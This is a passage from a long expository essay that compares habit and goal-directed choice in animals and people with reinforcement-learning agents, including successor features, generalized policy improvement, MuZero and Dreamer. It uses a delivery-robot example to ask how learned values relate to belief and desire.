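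Early in training, this favours the planning system, because it makes better use of a little experience. One walk through the building can show the planner how the rooms connect and where the reward is, and it can calculate the value of each move from that. The cached system learns the value of each place from its own estimate for the next one, so it takes several trips before the reward in the office affects the value stored for the hall. Both systems become more certain with practice. But Daw and his colleagues assumed that each step of looking ahead also introduces some error that practice does not remove. The cached system avoids this error because it doesn't look ahead, so its uncertainty eventually falls below the planner's and it takes over. If the food then loses its value, the rat keeps working for it.

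This theory also explains some exceptions to the effect of long training. An action right next to the food requires little looking ahead, so the planning system should control it for longer. As predicted, well-trained rats that keep pressing a lever for devalued food still make fewer visits to the tray where the food arrives. If a rat must learn about several actions and several foods, its cached values should take longer to settle, which may be why some rats remain sensitive to devaluation after extensive training.

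The theory does not show how the brain saves any effort. People usually explain habits as sparing the animal the work of planning, but a brain that must make a plan to see how uncertain it is has already done that work. Mehdi Keramati and his colleagues suggested in 2016 that the brain plans a few steps ahead and uses stored values for whatever lies beyond. A robot that planned only one step ahead in this way would find the stored 10 at the landing and still go forward. Agents with successor features also fall between the two robots, as do networks that learn to plan through model-free training.

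Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* has a different idea about how deliberate choice might give way to habit. It uses the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of the state under the agent's present policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the robot leaves the hall by each exit half the time, and always goes straight on from the landing to the office, the hall is worth 7, the average of 9 and 5. Going forward then has an advantage of 2, and taking the side door has an advantage of −2. Once the robot always goes forward, the hall is worth 9 and the advantage of going forward is 0. Dayan suggests that a habit forms at this point, when choice has nothing left to contribute, though he had not yet explored how the model would create it.

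Dickinson has made the related point that an animal that presses all the time no longer experiences not pressing and getting no food, so it may lose the knowledge that pressing brings food. Choice seems to protect against this. In one experiment, some participants trained with a choice of two actions, each of which played a different film clip, while others trained with one action at a time. The experimenters then showed them one of the clips until they were tired of it. Participants who had trained with a choice picked the action for the other clip, and the rest picked both actions equally often.

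### Do people form habits in the same way?

Evidence for the same change in people is much less secure. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues trained people to press keys for two different foods, some for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the foods until it no longer appealed to them. In the test, people with one day of training pressed less for that food, but people with three days pressed as before. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in experiments. In the two that used a task much like Tricomi's, people still pressed less for the food they no longer wanted, however long they had trained. Eva Pool's group repeated Tricomi's study at several sites, and Rani Gera's group repeated it in a brain scanner, as in the original. Neither found an effect of longer training.

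Pool, Gera and their colleagues noticed, however, that most of their participants had not changed their pressing after eating their fill, even with one day of training. They concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full can earn a snack to eat later, or press because there is nothing else to do. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to finish the session sooner.

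They therefore replaced the food with money. Participants pressed keys to earn gold bars and diamonds, which counted equally towards their payment. One group trained for one day, and the other trained for three days with six times as many blocks. The experimenters then told participants that gold would now reduce their payment, and tested everyone without delivering either reward. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 clearly shifted their effort away from gold. Most of the other 36 also shifted, but by less. People with three days of training were, if anything, more likely to clearly shift (40 of 52, against 31 of 55 with one day).

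The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the spoiled reward as less unpleasant. In the earlier food experiments, too, people whose liking for the devalued food had fallen less were less likely to change their pressing. The correlations are modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so differences in liking cannot account for all the persistence. But a person who still likes a food and presses for it is doing what a goal-directed agent would do. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think people do have habits but can usually hold them back when they have time to consider what they are doing, so a task without time pressure is a poor place to look for them.

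Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained two groups on the same task for six sessions, with 1,440 trials in all. Each of four coloured buildings called for one of two responses, and a correct press brought a picture of either a landscape or a face. In the test, participants had only 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare a response.

For one group, one of the outcomes lost its value, so participants had to hold back the responses that led to it. Even with half a second or less to prepare, they held back about 83% of the time, and more time made little difference. For the other group, no outcome lost value, but two of the buildings now called for the opposite response. With half a second or less, these participants were right on about 64% of trials with the changed buildings and 89% of trials with the unchanged ones. They gave the old responses much less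 often when they had more time. Repetition had clearly trained responses that people can make before they manage to follow a new instruction. But in this group the old response was wrong because the rules had changed, not because its outcome had become worthless, so the slips do not show people working for things they no longer want.

Rafei and colleagues also asked the devaluation group which outcome went with which building. Participants got 93% right on the first day and 79% on the last. Those who remembered less tended to distinguish less between the wanted and unwanted outcomes, although the relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded two people who pressed contrary to the instructions. Some apparent habits may therefore be due to forgetting which action leads to which outcome.

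Other recent findings are divided. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that, as with the pigeon, responding prevented the reward. This method also failed to detect habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes an experiment with a phone game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had received more training and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour and not to habit. If that holds up, someone who acts from habit may not be using cached values.

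### Does the rat at the lever want anything?

Under the standard mapping, the heavily trained rat's stored value for pressing would be a derived desire that has gone out of date. The desire came from the rat's desire for food, and it still depends on the food in a way, because experience of the devalued food would lower it. But derived desires are supposed to depend on their ends more directly. A coffee drinker who goes off coffee should not need several disappointing cups before she stops wanting to grind beans. If she finds herself at the grinder the next morning, she will probably say she wasn't thinking, not that she wanted ground beans as a means to a drink she dislikes.

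We can call the desire derived because of how the rat acquired it, but the label doesn't describe what the rat wants now. Using "derived" for both the grinder and the planner's way to the office hides the difference that devaluation reveals.

De Font-Reaulx's account treats value estimates as estimates of basic value, which suggests that the rat overestimates the value of pressing. This describes Balleine's fed rats well, since they had never eaten the food on a full stomach. It is less convincing about Adams's rats, which avoid the pellets but don't use that information in their estimate for pressing. Beliefs don't usually work like that. Someone who believes there is coffee in a tin, and hears that it has gone mouldy, stops expecting a good cup from it without having to open the tin several times. The stored value can be inaccurate, as a belief can, but it doesn't take account of the rat's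 other information when that would matter most. If Dickinson is right about constant pressing, the rat may also have lost the belief that pressing brings pellets, in which case it lacks a belief rather than holding a false one.

The rat may be acting from habit and not pursuing any goal. A habit, as usually defined, is a response that a stimulus triggers without any representation of a current goal. *The Addict in Us all* treats bad habits as able to defeat a person's good goals, and takes from Schroeder and Arpaly the example of an addict who habitually puts herself in situations where drugs are available. Mill similarly thought, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), that will begins as an offshoot of desire but can separate from it, so that people go on doing from habit what they would no longer choose for its own sake.

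This fits a robot that stores only "hall: forward" and no numbers, but it doesn't quite fit a robot with stored values. Suppose that, after the change to the office, the designer puts the robot in a storeroom it has never seen, with a door that opens on to the landing. The robot has no habit to follow there. But the first time it goes through the door, the number for doing so rises from 0 to 4.5, half of 0.9 × 10, because the landing still has its old value. The robot has begun to learn a new way to reach a place that was valuable only because of a reward that no longer exists, which it could not have learned from a stored response to the hall alone.

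Rats can do much the same. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli describes, rats first learned that a light came before sugar solution. The experimenters then made the solution aversive with lithium chloride. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that switched on the light but delivered no sugar, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. Psychologists call it conditioned reinforcement when an animal will work for a stimulus that was once neutral. Here the light remained reinforcing even though the rats no longer wanted the sugar.

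Rigoli concludes that the light, which began as a sign of something good, had become valuable in itself. On his account, the rat's experience of the light and sugar gives the light a cached value, which then enters the reward function that the rat uses when it plans. This would explain how many people come to want money for itself, as Mill observed, though it is worth only what it buys. In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy for motives that outlive their origins in this way. His examples included a former sailor who longs for the sea after he stops earning his living on it. Sripada's football fan, who still cares about the Lions after his father has died, would be another.

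The experiment does not establish that much. The robot in the storeroom also learns a new action because it leads to the landing, though nobody has altered its reward function. Its learning rule reinforces actions that lead to a state with a high stored value, even if that value is out of date. Parkinson's rats may have learned to press in the same way, without planning to get the light or having it as an end. Rigoli considers the objection that cached values cannot by definition be part of a reward function, and replies that this is too strict if reward functions can be learned at all. That is a fair reply to a point about definitions, but it leaves open whether the rats were using an altered reward function or an old value.

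A second devaluation would help to decide. The experimenter could make the light unpleasant to the rats while they are away from the lever, then test them on the lever with the light disconnected. If they pressed less, that would mean they had been pressing because they expected the light and wanted it. If they pressed as much as before, they would look more like the robot.

Rigoli's best evidence for new ends is an experiment by Rescorla. Rats learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light, with no food in this second stage. After Rescorla devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli infers that they valued the light partly as a means to food, and the tone only for itself. But Rescorla measured only how the rats reacted to the tone, and nobody has yet found out whether rats would work to hear it after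 the food had lost its value.

A light that keeps appearing without food gradually stops motivating the rat, as a stored value should when experience keeps contradicting it. The former sailor's longing, however, does not fade when he stops earning a living at sea. Rigoli points out that the rat's loss of motivation need not mean the value has gone, since animals' learned reactions often return when the signal appears in a different place, and sometimes just after time has passed. It is not yet known whether their willingness to work for the signal returns too.

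## Successor features: a stored map of the future and separate reward weights

The delivery robot with stored values kept going to the office after the reward there was gone, because each value combined where an action leads with the reward for getting there, and the robot could not update the reward alone. A learner can avoid this problem by storing its predictions of what it will meet after each action separately from how much each of those things is worth, and multiplying the two when it has to choose.

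Successor features only partly separate belief from desire, because the robot's predictions depend on its earlier reward weights. In the hall, the robot behaves as if all its final ends were in its current weights, but on the landing it does not.

### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, to help learners generalize. Two doors that open on to the same corridor lead to nearly the same future, so what a learner finds out about one should carry over to the other. Two rooms on either side of a solid wall may be a foot apart, but people leaving them pass through different places, so a learner that finds something good near one room should not expect it near the other.

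Dayan's successor representation holds a number for each pair of states, which is how often the agent can expect to be in the second state if it starts in the first and follows its policy. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do:

M(s, s′) = expected value of [ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ² 1(s₂ = s′) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state s, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. The term 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a robot that starts in the hall and always goes forward, the entry for the hall is 1, since it is there now, and the entry for the landing is 0.9. Its move from the hall earns 0 and its move from the landing earns 10, so the hall is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, as before.

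Dayan's method gives the same values as the ordinary calculation because it only regroups the terms of the return. The ordinary calculation adds up rewards step by step along the possible futures, while Dayan's first adds up the expected time in each state and then applies the rewards. As *Reward Bases* points out, a learner that has stored these expected times can work out its new values as soon as the rewards change.

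### Features and weights

A table with an entry for every pair of states becomes enormous in any realistic setting. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with features, which can be anything about a step that a number can describe, such as whether it ends in the office or how far a robot arm is from a target. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features:

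r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

Each φ (phi) is a feature of the step, and each w is the weight that fixes how much the feature is worth. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can come outside the sum of future rewards, which leaves

Q(s, a) = ψ₁(s, a)w₁ + ψ₂(s, a)w₂ + …

The ψ (psi) terms are the successor features. The first is the discounted total of feature 1 that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

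The delivery robot needs only two features, "enters the office" and "takes the side door", with weights of 10 and 5. Its policy is to go forward every time. The table shows the robot's stored predictions, the values that follow from them, and what happens when the designer sets the office weight to 0.

| State | Action | Predicted office | Predicted side door | Value, weights (10, 5) | Value, weights (0, 5) | True best value, weights (0, 5) |
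|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | forward | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Hall | side door | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Landing | forward | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing | back | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 4.5 |

The robot learns its predictions much as it learned its values, with a feature in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α [ φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ]

In this rule, a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. With α at 0.5, the landing's prediction for the office rises to 0.5 on the first trip and 0.75 on the second. The hall's prediction rises to 0.225 on the second trip. These are the Q-learning values divided by 10. Reward does not appear in the rule, so the robot could learn its predictions in a building that gave no reward. It learns the weights separately, by comparing the reward it receives at each step with the reward that its features and weights predict.

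If nobody tells the robot about the overnight change, it enters the office on the first morning, receives nothing, and lowers the office weight from 10 to 5. The next morning, going forward from the hall is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 for the side door, so the robot takes the side door. The robot with stored values spent that second trip walking between the hall and the landing.

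### The weights as desires

The predictions can be read as the robot's beliefs and the weights as its final desires. Barreto and colleagues encourage this reading when they compare a change of weights to an animal's shift from valuing water when thirsty to valuing food when hungry, and when they call the weights the agent's "taste". *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) similarly treats each weight as a preference for a feature.

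This reading also fits the way derived desires are supposed to behave, which is to weaken as soon as the end behind them does. The heavily trained rats' pressing failed that requirement, but the successor robot's interest in the landing meets it. When the robot is in the hall, that interest is 0.9 × 10, a prediction times a weight, so it disappears when the weight becomes 0, before the robot has made any disappointing trips. A rat that stored "pressing brings pellets" and kept a separate weight for pellets would stop pressing once the pellets had made it ill.

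However, the weights can reflect more than what an agent ultimately wants. In another of Barreto and colleagues' examples, an agent makes several goods whose prices vary, and a new set of prices is a new set of weights. Someone who makes chairs for sale wants the chairs only for the money, so a weight can stand for a derived desire. Barreto and colleagues also note that a weight can indicate how available a feature is as well as how desirable. The robot's weight of 10 for the office might represent a reward of 20 that it gets half the time, because the recipient is often out. If the robot learned that the recipient now works longer hours, the weight should rise even though the robot's desires were the same, so the weight would partly reflect the robot's beliefs.

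How much the separation achieves depends on the choice of features. Barreto and colleagues note that their formula can fit any reward function, because the reward itself can serve as a feature. If a robot used the reward as its only feature, with a weight of 1, its successor feature would be the ordinary action value. Like the robot with stored values, it would keep walking to the office.

### Predictions that assume the old ends

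After the designer sets the office weight to 0, the successor robot on the landing correctly calculates that going forward is worth 0. It also calculates that going back is worth 0, though it could go back and use the side door for a discounted value of 4.5. It therefore has no reason to prefer either move, and if it goes forward, it ends up in the office with no reward.

The mistake comes from the 0.81. It is a correct prediction for the old policy, since a robot that goes back to the hall and then follows that policy will enter the office on its third step. But this robot would now take the side door once it reached the hall. It evaluates going back as if its later choices would still serve its former ends.

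People can make the same mistake. A woman who has given up smoking may turn down a break with her colleagues because she still expects it to end with a cigarette. She no longer wants the cigarette, but her expectation about herself is left over from when she did, so she misses the conversation.

Robots can therefore learn different maps of the same building. If the designer had trained another robot there when the reward for reaching the office was only 2, it would have learned to leave by the side door, and to go back to that door if it was on the landing. Its prediction for "back" would then be (0, 0.9) instead of (0.81, 0). Neither robot would be wrong about the building, but they would store different numbers because they were trained to want different things. A defender of the belief reading can rightly answer that predictions about one's own conduct depend on one's desires, but such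 predictions ought to change when the desires do, and the robot's don't until it has new experience. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes this as a tradeoff of storing predictions, since the agent can answer only certain queries accurately.

One remedy is to learn the map while the robot moves at random, choosing each exit half the time wherever it is. Its prediction is then about (0.56, 0.25) for going forward from the hall and about (0.25, 0.56) for going back from the landing. With weights of (0, 5), it correctly goes back from the landing, although it values this at 2.8, well below 4.5. With weights of (6, 5), it values going forward from the hall at about 4.7 and takes the side door, although a robot that walked straight to the office would get 5.4. Because the map was learned without pursuing any particular end, it gives too low a value to anything that takes several deliberate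 steps to reach.

### Choosing among several old policies

Barreto and colleagues' remedy, generalized policy improvement, is to keep several maps, one for each policy the agent has learned. When the weights change, the agent works out what each action would be worth under every stored policy. It gives each action the highest of these figures and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes max ψᵢ(s, a) · w

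The maximum inside is over the stored policies i, and the dot stands for multiplying each prediction by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose the robot has one map for its old office policy and another for the side-door policy. With weights of (0, 5), the side-door map gives "back" on the landing a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot goes back. Using both maps can also do better than following either policy alone. If the office weight is 5.2 and the side-door weight is 5, the side door is the better choice from the hall, because walking to the office is worth only 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68. From the landing, the office is better, because entering it is worth 5.2 and going back for the side door is worth 4.5. A robot that takes the higher-valued option in each place is right in both, whereas each policy alone is wrong in one of them.

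Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones, in any state, if the stored values are exact. If the values may be wrong by up to ε (epsilon), the combined policy can be worse by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for the robot. They also proved a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. With exact values, the limit is proportional to the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. This makes precise the idea that someone who has solved a similar problem should do reasonably well, but the limit can be very loose. For example, when the office weight drops from 10 to 0, the limit is a loss of 200, although the most anyone can earn in the building is 5.

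The method works much better in practice than that suggests. In one experiment, the agent moved through four rooms, collecting three kinds of objects on the way to a goal. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned on average over twice as much as a method that reused old policies without them, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In another experiment, the agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints and trained to reach 4 of 12 targets. While it practised one target, it also improved at the others, including the eight it never trained on.

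So a learner can cope with new ends by drawing on policies it learned for old ones, but what it can do immediately is limited by what the old ends gave it reason to learn. If the robot has only ever gone to the office, it has a single map and no others to include in the maximum.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Successor features and full planning both respond immediately to a change in reward, so the usual devaluation tests cannot distinguish them. They respond differently when the routes change. If builders block the way from the landing to the office, a planner that receives this information replans at once. The successor robot's entry for the hall still predicts 0.9 of an office visit, so the robot will head for the office and run into the barrier.

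Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test people. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. In each game, they first watched two chains of three states, shown one picture at a time, and learned which starting picture led to the larger reward. They then watched the chains again from the middle picture. In some games the experimenters had swapped the rewards at the ends of the two chains. In others they had swapped the links, so that each middle picture now led to the other ending. In control games nothing changed. At the end of each game, participants rated which starting picture they preferred.

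Either swap made the other starting picture the better one. But participants had not seen the starting pictures since the change, so a learner with stored values would not have revised those values. A planner would revise its preference equally after either change. A learner with a successor representation would revise its preference only after the change in rewards. After the other change, its entry for each starting picture would still list the old ending.

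People revised their preferences after both changes, but more after a change in rewards (t = 2.89 for the difference, p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer after a change in links, as expected if they were working out the consequences afresh. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of participants gives a standardized difference of about 0.4 between the two kinds of change, and about 1.2 between changed links and no change. Participants therefore responded substantially to changed links, and Momennejad and colleagues explain the results with a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

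In the second experiment, participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. It included a further condition to address the possibility that people simply find links harder to learn than rewards. Only the amounts of reward changed, but the best opening choice now depended on choosing differently in a later room, which is the same difficulty the robot had on the landing. Participants had no new links to learn, so slow learning of links could not explain a failure. Momennejad and colleagues again found people more sensitive to changed rewards than to changed routes, and *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their work as showing that people have difficulty with this condition too.

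| Learner | Rewards change | Links change | Best later choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | no revision | no revision | no revision |
| Successor representation, learned under its own policy | full revision | no revision | no revision |
| Planner | full revision | full revision | full revision |
| People | most revision | partial revision | difficulty |

The sceptic's explanation is still possible. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which used a similar task, simulated a planner that learns about rewards three times as fast as it learns about links, and compared it with learners that have successor representations. Such a planner would do worse after changes in links even though it stores no long-range predictions. The same study simulated a successor representation learned from random choices. Like the wandering robot's, it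 need not fail when the best later choice changes. The further condition is therefore good evidence against a planner that is slow to learn links, but weaker evidence about which kind of map people would have instead.

Researchers had humans and rats find a hidden goal in an open maze while barriers kept moving, and the paths of both were most like those of simulated agents with a successor representation. Momennejad and colleagues cite findings that the representation captures many properties of place cells, hippocampal cells that respond when an animal is in a particular place. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses it to explain latent learning, in which an animal explores a maze without reward and later uses what it learned to reach a reward. On this account, unlike an ordinary map of the maze, what the animal learns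 depends on how it moved while exploring.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that the brain may make choices that look like planning with little more than the machinery of model-free learning, applied to predictions of future states instead of to the present state. If so, the rats that pressed less for spoiled food after short training may not have been planning. The illness may have changed a separate weight they had for the food.

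### Values in the way an agent divides up the world

The robot's predictions still reflected its old ends, and its list of features may reflect them too. Barreto and colleagues note that there is no point in having more features than rewarded events. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) likewise observes that features often represent what the agent cares about. The landing has no feature because it was never rewarded. If the designer began to reward parcels left there, no setting of the two weights could express the new reward. The robot would respond at once, however, if the office were rewarded again.

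Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what people value. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy matters, and she feels no guilt about it. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her week into Shabbat and the rest. If she had asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, with secular values in her explicit thoughts and some of her old religious values in the way she sorts her options.

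The obvious reply is that Masha's divisions merely reflect values, past or present, and are not values themselves. Aronowitz grants that this is right for some artificial agents. A designer who wants a robot to walk through hedge mazes can fix the reward and then choose the most useful way of representing a maze, which is the one with the largest value of

benefit of the plans it allows − cost of using it

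A robot that trims a maze's hedges needs to represent their height, but one that only walks through the maze can use a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's job from its representation, but the job came first and explains why the robot represents what it does.

Aronowitz argues that this is not how the explanation works in people. Her evidence is research on how people divide what they see into events. French tends to use a new verb when a moving thing changes direction, and German tends not to. When researchers asked people to watch videos and press a key when a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press at a change of direction. People also place boundaries where someone moves from indoors to outdoors, or where something surprising happens. These divisions have sources other than what a person currently finds rewarding, and because they are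 hard to revise, they can persist after the person's explicit values have changed.

This shows that the divisions don't reflect *present* reward, but it doesn't show that they are values. If distinguishing things were enough for valuing them, French speakers would care more than Germans about whether people turn left on their way upstairs, and presumably they don't. Aronowitz needs cases like Masha's, where the division originally came from a value, and she says she knows of no experiments on whether past values persist in present divisions.

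Aronowitz also makes an argument about how people can improve. Hamza always picks the option he thinks best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares single panes with double panes and never considers the coating, which matters far more to birds. On the simpler view, he cares fully about birds but has represented the choice badly, while on Aronowitz's view he is ambivalent and could become consistent by caring less. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with a brother who does that he picks up his brother's way of sorting things. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though she is not sure others will find this intuitive.

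Her view does explain how experience could produce new ends without any change in reward, which was hard to see with Sripada's fixed reward function. But people can also pick up habits of attention from sources nobody would want to learn values from. Someone who works beside a snob for years may start to notice people's shoes. It is more natural to say that he is at risk of caring about shoes than that he now has a reason to. His habit makes a new end easier to acquire, as the robot's office feature makes it easy to want the office again, but that is different from already having the end.

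We can draw the same distinction for Masha by seeing how she reacts when her old categories get in the way. If a friend points out that her favourite restaurant doesn't sort its menu by meat and dairy, and she shrugs and orders, then sorting food that way was a habit of planning. If she is uneasy when the two arrive on one plate, part of her still cares about keeping them separate. On Aronowitz's account, she values the distinction between meat and dairy in both cases.

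### Do facts and values come from a common goal?

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and reject the idea that an agent first describes the world and then evaluates it. They define a goal as a ranking of experiences, which they treat as probability distributions over sequences of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek for an end or purpose. The goal therefore determines both which experiences are better and which differences between them matter.

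In their example, someone is considering six routes to a park. If she wants only to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass her café and those that don't. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that things we group under one concept have nothing in common except that they serve the same purpose. On his view, different objects count as cups because a thirsty person can drink from them.

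This would leave the delivery robot with no separate weights to change. If its goal were to get the parcel to the office, it would treat every route that ends there as equivalent, however long it took. If its goal were to leave by the side door, it would group the same routes differently. Changing the goal would change the states themselves, so no map would be left over from the old goal to cause the mistake on the landing.

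That is an advantage in theory, but it assumes a lot. To sort routes by whether they pass the café, the walker must already know where the café is, which doesn't depend on whether she wants coffee. Amir and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires one. So the descriptive part of the agent does not come entirely from its goal. The goal gives rise to a way of grouping the possibilities that the model provides, and a defender of the division between belief and desire can accept that people group things by their purposes.

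Amir and colleagues present their theory as complementing the claim that values are embedded in the way people represent states. Masha is a difficult case for their theory. If her categories came from her present goals, the meat and dairy question should have disappeared when her religion did. They could say that she still has the old goal, but then they would be inferring her ends from her categories. Or they could say that her categories have not caught up, which admits that her categories and goals can differ. The successor robot has the same kind of mismatch, because its designer changed its weights overnight but only further experience will change its predictions.

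## Agents that plan with a learned model of reward

The planner in the earlier examples had a correct list of the rewards in the building. Engineers can rarely supply such a list, so most planning agents learn a reward model, which predicts rewards based on the ones they have received. An agent that plans with a reward model compares possible futures by their predicted rewards, and it learns the real rewards only after it acts. If its final ends are in a reward function, that could be the environment's function or the agent's model of it, and the two can differ.

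### What MuZero and Dreamer learn

DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that at the three board games MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules.

MuZero turns its recent observations into an internal state, a large array of numbers. Its dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, then computes the next internal state and predicts the reward for that step. Its prediction function takes any internal state and computes a value estimate and a policy, which here is a probability for each action. MuZero can simulate a long sequence of moves by chaining these functions.

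To choose a move, it runs 800 such simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. Each one starts from the present state and follows the moves that have scored best so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a state that is new to the search, it stops there and scores the path:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

The r terms are the predicted rewards along the path, and v is the value estimate for the state where the path ends. MuZero averages the scores for each move and tends to play the move it has tried most often. If the delivery robot searched one step ahead from the hall, it would add a predicted reward of 0 to 0.9 times its value estimate for the landing, which makes 9. If it searched two steps ahead, it would again get 9, but now from the reward model's prediction of 10 for entering the office. The result of a deeper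 search depends more on predicted rewards and less on stored values.

Dreamer learns to act by practising inside its model of the world. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer starts from situations it remembers and imagines the next 16 steps, predicting the reward at each. A value network, the critic, learns to predict the returns in these imagined futures. A policy network, the actor, learns to favour actions that do better than the critic predicted. When Dreamer acts, it takes an action from the actor without looking ahead. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which presents the previous version, explains that the model stays fixed during this practice,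 so the actor cannot get more reward by changing the model.

| Component | Target in MuZero | Target in Dreamer | Role when MuZero acts | Role when Dreamer acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | none of its own; it learns through errors in the other three | the next observation, in compressed form | imagines each step | keeps track of the present state |
| Reward model | the reward received | the reward received | scores each imagined step | none |
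| Value estimate | the result of the game, or in Atari the next few rewards plus a later search estimate | returns in imagined futures and, with less weight, in remembered ones | scores the end of each imagined path | none |
| Policy | the moves that the search tried most | actions that beat the critic's estimate | guides the search | chooses the action |

MuZero uses its reward model to choose every move, whereas Dreamer uses its reward model only during training. If an agent's ends must be in something it uses when it acts, Dreamer's reward model has shaped its ends but does not contain them.

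### A reward model that is out of date

Planning lets an agent respond at once to a change in reward only if its reward model reflects the change. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to predict a reward of 10 for entering the office, and the designer changes that reward to 0 overnight without telling it. In the morning the robot plans ahead and still sets off for the office. Looking further ahead would not help, because the mistake is in the reward prediction. If the robot is still learning, one unrewarded visit can lower its prediction enough to send it to the side door on the next trip, as happened with the successor robot. If the designer has frozen the model, the robot will keep going to the office every morning.

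An engineer could update the model directly by setting its prediction for the office to 0. This would be enough for a planner that always looked ahead to the end of the task, but MuZero's kind of planner also relies on stored value estimates, which would still be 9 for the hall and 10 for the landing. Suppose the robot looks two steps ahead. From the hall, one plan is to walk to the landing and back, which earns nothing but ends in a place valued at 9. That plan scores 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, which beats the 5 for the side door, so the robot goes to the landing. From there, its best plan is to go to the hall and back, which scores 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. It paces between the two until further learning lowers the stored values. To take the side door straight away, it would have to look at least six steps ahead from the hall, because discounting then reduces the old value to about 4.8.

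The same correction would not change Dreamer's behaviour the next morning, because its actor chooses without using the reward model. If Dreamer practised overnight, however, it could learn to use the side door without another trip to the office. The old reward would still have some influence on what it learned, because the critic also learns from remembered trips in which the office paid 10.

The standard mapping fits the pacing robot fairly well. Its reward model no longer predicts any reward for the office, and its stored values are derived desires that have not yet been updated to match. But the mapping doesn't determine which of the two will control the robot's behavior, which here depends on how far ahead the robot looks.

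### What MuZero's model represents

Unlike the robot's model, which contains a hall, a landing and an office, MuZero's model need not contain anything so recognisable. Its internal states only have to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require them to match the environment's real states or to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen.

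Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, training a variant of MuZero pushes its model towards value equivalence for the policy that collects its data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that enlarging the set of policies and value functions leaves fewer acceptable models, until in the limit only the true one remains. If a delivery robot always goes forward, a model that is value-equivalent for that policy must get the value of the route to the office right, but it could be badly wrong about the side door.

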